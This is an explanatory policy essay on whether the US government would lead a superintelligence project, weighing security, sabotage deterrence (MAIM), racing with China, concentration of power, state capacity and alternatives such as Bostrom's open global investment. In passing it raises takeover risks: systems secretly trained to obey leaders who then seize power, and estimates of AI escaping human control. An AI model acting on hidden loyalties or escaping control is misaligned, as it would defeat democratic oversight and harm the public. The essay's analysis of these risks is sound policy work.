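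The government's record on security is mixed. The Army ran the Manhattan Project behind fences with vetted staff, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

The security argument makes more federal involvement very likely, but mostly to oversee companies and help protect them. It would give officials a stronger reason to take direct control if spies stole an important model from a company that had followed the rules, because oversight and protection would then have failed.

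### Would rivals sabotage a national project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, warn that rivals might attack a national superintelligence project before it could finish. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and perhaps disarm nuclear powers.
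2. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. They would therefore sabotage the project while they still could, starting with covert tampering and moving up, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers.
4. A state that expected this would hold back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival succeeds.

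MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction against the usual conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) replies to that critique and several others.

| What deterrence needs | Doubt raised by MIRI | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A line that a state must cross on the way to superintelligence | AI may take over research gradually, and the last stage could be too fast to stop | Fully automated research is a usable line, and most projections allow months or years after it |
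| A way to see a rival cross it | Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model can do | Spying comes first, and the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections |
| A clear warning | The proposal doesn't define the line precisely | Ambiguous threats already deter cyberattacks on the US power grid |
| The ability to stop the project | Sabotage mostly causes delay | Frontier data centers are hard to hide, and their suppliers are easy to disrupt |
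| A cost greater than the prize | A delay is a small cost beside the hope of world dominance | Even a determined state would have to spend heavily on defense, which would slow its research |

MIRI's critique cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, as evidence on how much sabotage can delay a project. The worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects have continued at a slower pace.

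But a delay can decide a close race. Mahmood put China about seven months behind the American frontier. If a national project kept all its compute at one site, a six-month outage there would use up nearly the whole lead. If it spread the compute evenly over ten sites, losing one for six months would take away about 18 days' worth of its total computing. Dispersing the project would therefore make it safer from sabotage, but it would also give spies more sites to target.

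The larger problem is that good security and deterrence work against each other. The deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Harris and Harris recommend nearly the opposite, with heavily protected sites and covert operations against Chinese AI from the start. A president who relied on this kind of deterrence would have to deliberately leave the country's most important technology somewhat exposed, and would have trouble defending that to Congress.

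A private project may be no safer than a government one. Harris and Harris think that China would also steal from and sabotage a company that was close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger to superintelligence itself, whoever builds it. The remaining difference is how rivals would interpret the work. Beijing can still see today's American models as commercial products, but it would probably see a federal crash program as an attempt at military dominance.

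Fear of provoking China is a reason to avoid an announced Manhattan Project, though the government could hide its role behind contracts. An attack on an American data center would strengthen the case for government leadership. Companies can't threaten a foreign state with retaliation, so they would need the government's protection and might accept its terms. A deal with China to hold back on AGI would also require the government to be able to stop American companies, but it could do that as an overseer without leading the project.

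### Would one project reduce racing?

A merger would end the race among the American companies that joined it. They would no longer have to cut safety work for fear that OpenAI or Google might release a model first. But Forethought's researchers point out that the companies would also lose some good incentives, since competitors examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible. Regulation could also slow several companies at once, without a merger.

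The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling American compute brought the next generation of models forward by a year, as Berg and Ho's figures suggest, and China did not respond, a seven-month lead would grow to 19 months. The United States could then pause development for a year to test its system and still be ahead.

That plan could fail in several ways. China might merge its own projects and speed up by the same amount, leaving the lead at seven months. It might steal the weights and erase most of the lead at once. Bureaucracy might make a merged American project slower than expected. And even if the lead did grow, officials who had persuaded Congress to pay for a race would find it politically difficult to pause. The argument that a project could allow more time for safety is therefore weak unless China is short of chips and the United States keeps its secrets.

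### Who would be safer with the power?

Supporters of government control would rather have elected officials decide how to use AGI than a few chief executives. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, complained in March 2026 that the military was "dependent on this one provider who wants to insert their policy preferences". Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes him while arguing against government control. Altman agreed with part of his case. "The government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies," he said during the same dispute, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?*

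This argument has some merit. Congress can investigate a president and voters can remove one, but voters can't remove the head of a company like Anthropic.

Forethought's researchers expect the government to work closely with AI developers in any case. If they are right, the choice is between a government that deals with several independent companies and a government joined to a single project. They think a single project would concentrate power in several ways. No competitor would have the expertise to notice and expose wrongdoing. The project would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A president could also control one project more closely than several. In the worst case, the people in charge could secretly train the systems to obey them personally, then use the systems to seize power.

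Forethought's researchers suggest that the danger might be reduced by limiting a central project to basic training and safety tests, and requiring it to share slightly less advanced models with companies that would adapt and sell them. This would probably still be a government-led project, because officials would decide what to train and when to share it. Officials could also repeal the sharing rules, whereas a company with strong competitors has to keep selling its models.

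Harris and Harris propose that several leaders approve the riskiest decisions. They compare this to the nuclear chain of command, which is a poor model because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The Manhattan Project is not reassuring either. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it and that Vice President Harry Truman did not.

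How much these dangers should count depends on how likely AI is to escape everyone's control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent. They tentatively conclude that centralizing would do more harm than good. The AI safety researchers whom Harris and Harris interviewed usually gave a 10 to 80 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance near 80 percent might accept a dangerous concentration of power if it made a careful pause much more likely.

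Concern about concentrated power is a serious political obstacle to a national project now, because the Democrats who will control Congress would have to give Trump control of AGI. The same concern could become a reason for a project if a company began to seem more powerful than the government. Power may also become more concentrated without a national project. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies.

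### Could the government run it?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues against nationalization because he thinks that the government lacks the organizational capacity and that a takeover would make America lose the race, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Many supporters of a project also worry about the government's capacity. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists who discussed it with Harris and Harris doubted that the government could run the work day to day, and some of them worked for the government.

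**Pay.** If the government hired AI researchers itself, it would have to match offers far above its own pay scale. The top salary on its main scale was $195,200 in 2025. That June, Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, more than 500 times that salary. The government could avoid this problem by using a private operator to run a government laboratory, which can pay more than the federal scale, or by contracting with a company, which can keep its existing salaries.

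**Clearances.** A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2024 and 2025, as long as Google took to merge its two AI labs and release a model. The government can grant interim clearances while it finishes its checks, and Harris and Harris think private firms could do the checks faster and better. The wait matters less if the government clears the key people before it decides on a project.

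**Foreign-born researchers.** The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Noncitizens generally can't hold an American security clearance. The government can give some of them limited access to secrets, and Harris and Harris want it to expand that program greatly. But they also consider Chinese pressure on researchers with relatives in China one of the main ways secrets leak. A project could admit these researchers and risk leaks, or exclude them and lose many of the best people to competitors. The Manhattan Project also relied on scientists from abroad, but few of them could have continued the work at a rival company.

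One argument against a government-led project is that federal procurement can be slow. The Pentagon began planning a $10 billion cloud computing system in 2017 and chose Microsoft in 2019. Amazon sued, the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021, and it signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022. Over the same period, AI advanced from ChatGPT's predecessors to ChatGPT. Officials can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with Covid vaccines. But an AGI project would also need steady money, so Harris and Harris recommend funds that agencies can carry over from year to year.

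**Lost revenue.** OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $138 billion a year at their current rate. A project that kept their models secret and stopped selling them would give up that revenue, which is slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending scaled to today's GDP. The government would probably also have to honor or settle the companies' large computing contracts. Harris and Harris propose letting investors earn money from any model the project could safely sell. That would preserve most of the revenue if the secret models were only slightly better than the public ones, but not if customers had switched from the older models to foreign competitors.

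These problems are much worse for a government that builds AGI itself than for one that directs private companies. They make a new federal laboratory very unlikely to lead, but are weaker evidence against a merger in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers keep their jobs.

Harris and Harris propose a similar compromise, in which the Department of Energy would supervise a partnership with private developers. Investors would keep paying for improvements in AI, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight. Such a project might not meet the test for government leadership, because companies could still supply most of the compute and choose much of the research.

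Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would have to pick which companies and technical approaches to support, replacing the market's trial and error. He expects them to favor well-connected firms. This is a real danger if the best route to AGI is still unknown, but it matters less if the companies already agree on the route, since they would mostly pursue it with or without the government.

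### Bostrom's alternative: let the world buy shares

Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which people and governments around the world own the company or companies that build AGI. The host government, probably the US government, would still set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to seize the company or companies.

He gives an example with three kinds of shares, carrying one, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that agreed to rules for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to founders. Any one foreign country might own up to 20 percent of the company.

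Bostrom considers this fairer than a national project. The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's people, so an American project would leave 95.8 percent without a share. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be

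1 − 0.042 = 0.958

He estimates the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal. The comparison is fair for money but less convincing for political influence, because Americans without savings can vote in an election but would have no direct vote in the company under his plan.

The plan is also meant to discourage a takeover. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose one. Rival governments could profit from American success instead of attacking it, though Bostrom doesn't expect this alone to make China give up its own work.

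He also suggests putting some data centers abroad and giving foreign governments a collective power to shut the system down. Suppose nine countries each hold a digital key, and the data centers run only while at least four send regular approval. It would then take six countries withholding approval to stop the system. The arrangement would make an American seizure much less useful, but it would also make it harder for Washington to protect the weights from spies or keep control in a crisis, so the officials most worried about security would probably refuse.

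Anthropic's share sale in November moved the United States a little closer to this arrangement, because foreigners can now buy the company's ordinary shares. But the founders still have most of the votes. The promise not to nationalize is also weak, since a later Congress could change the law. Bostrom admits that AI companies could be tempting targets because they could have enormous profits and few employees to defend them at elections.

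### Partnerships and contracts

The United States could also lead a project with its allies. One model is Intelsat, the international organization that built a satellite communications network starting in 1964. Member countries invested money, earned a financial return, and received votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the network. The United States dominated at first, but other countries gained influence over time. Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from helping to create a competing network.

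A multinational AI project could give allies a reason to contribute money, chips and electricity, and make it harder for one president to misuse the system. But negotiating membership and votes would take time, and people from more countries would have access to the project's secrets. The project would still count as US-led if American officials led the training and controlled access, even if they shared some decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership among countries caught between American and Chinese companies, citing CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. If that partnership reached AGI first without the US government in charge, the prediction that the US government will take the lead would be wrong.

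In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret military project would lose the public's trust and push China to race. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They prefer an open civilian program modeled on Apollo, which would fund safety research, electricity, better data, and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also help schools and small businesses use AI. The government would spend heavily under this plan but could leave the largest training runs to companies.

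A contract modeled on Operation Warp Speed would involve less government control. Officials could pay several developers to build protected data centers and promise to buy the first models that passed agreed security and safety tests. The companies would compete on methods and keep their commercial business.

The government would have less bargaining power over frontier AI developers than it has over weapons makers. Government purchases made up nearly three-quarters of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2024, while the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about 0.3 percent of what the company now earns in a year. To direct a frontier developer through contracts alone, the government would have to become a much bigger customer or provide something scarce, such as electricity.

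With so many alternatives, a single government project isn't inevitable. Nor does the rising cost of training guarantee one, as Forethought's researchers explain. If *n* equal projects divide total revenue *R*, and each costs *C*, each can cover its costs as long as

*R* ÷ *n* ≥ *C*

If AGI brought in $300 billion a year and each project cost $100 billion, the market could support three. Costs would lead to a monopoly only if each project cost more than half of total revenue.

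### Who wants what in 2026

Few influential people are campaigning for the government to run AGI research. Public calls for government action are mostly about ownership, money and security. But when the Harris brothers were visiting a frontier developer, a researcher privately asked Jeremie Harris to recommend nationalization, telling him "I would urge you to be more ambitious."

On the left, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After some readers took this as a plea to rescue the industry, Ackerman clarified that he wanted confiscation and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare", though the Constitution would require the government to pay them considerably more. He also objects that the companies are becoming part of the security state, but seizing them would give the security state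 direct control of the models unless Congress also restricted how it could use them.

Senator Sanders's plan is less sweeping, though still radical. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund that held the public's shares. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further and says executives who predict devastating job losses have little reason to object to sharing ownership.

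The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the government should turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Anthropic's successful share sale has made that less likely for now, but their proposal is one of the few that could put the government directly in charge of frontier research.

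Company leaders mostly discuss nationalization as a threat. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the developers, as Fortune (2026) reported. He had warned in March that an industry that promised to eliminate office jobs while refusing to help the military was inviting a government takeover. The warning suits Palantir's interests, since it sells software to the military. But voters' anger about jobs could well create support for government control, which the arguments about AGI have not done.

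Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI might be better as a government project, but then called a "close partnership" between governments and developers "super important", according to SoylentNews. In the same online discussion, someone asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, said no: "We control which models we deploy." That control is one of the main powers that a government project would take from OpenAI.

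Opposition to a government-led project comes mainly from free-market conservatives and libertarians. Thierer rejects both nationalization and partial public ownership, and prefers broad taxes or general rules. The Cato Institute (2026) also favors a light-touch approach. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June against both nationalization and federal stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

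Trump has shown more sympathy for public ownership than many of his allies. He said in June that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics, according to CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. A deal between them is imaginable because it would offer money to voters in both parties, but it would probably make the government a part-owner without putting it in charge.
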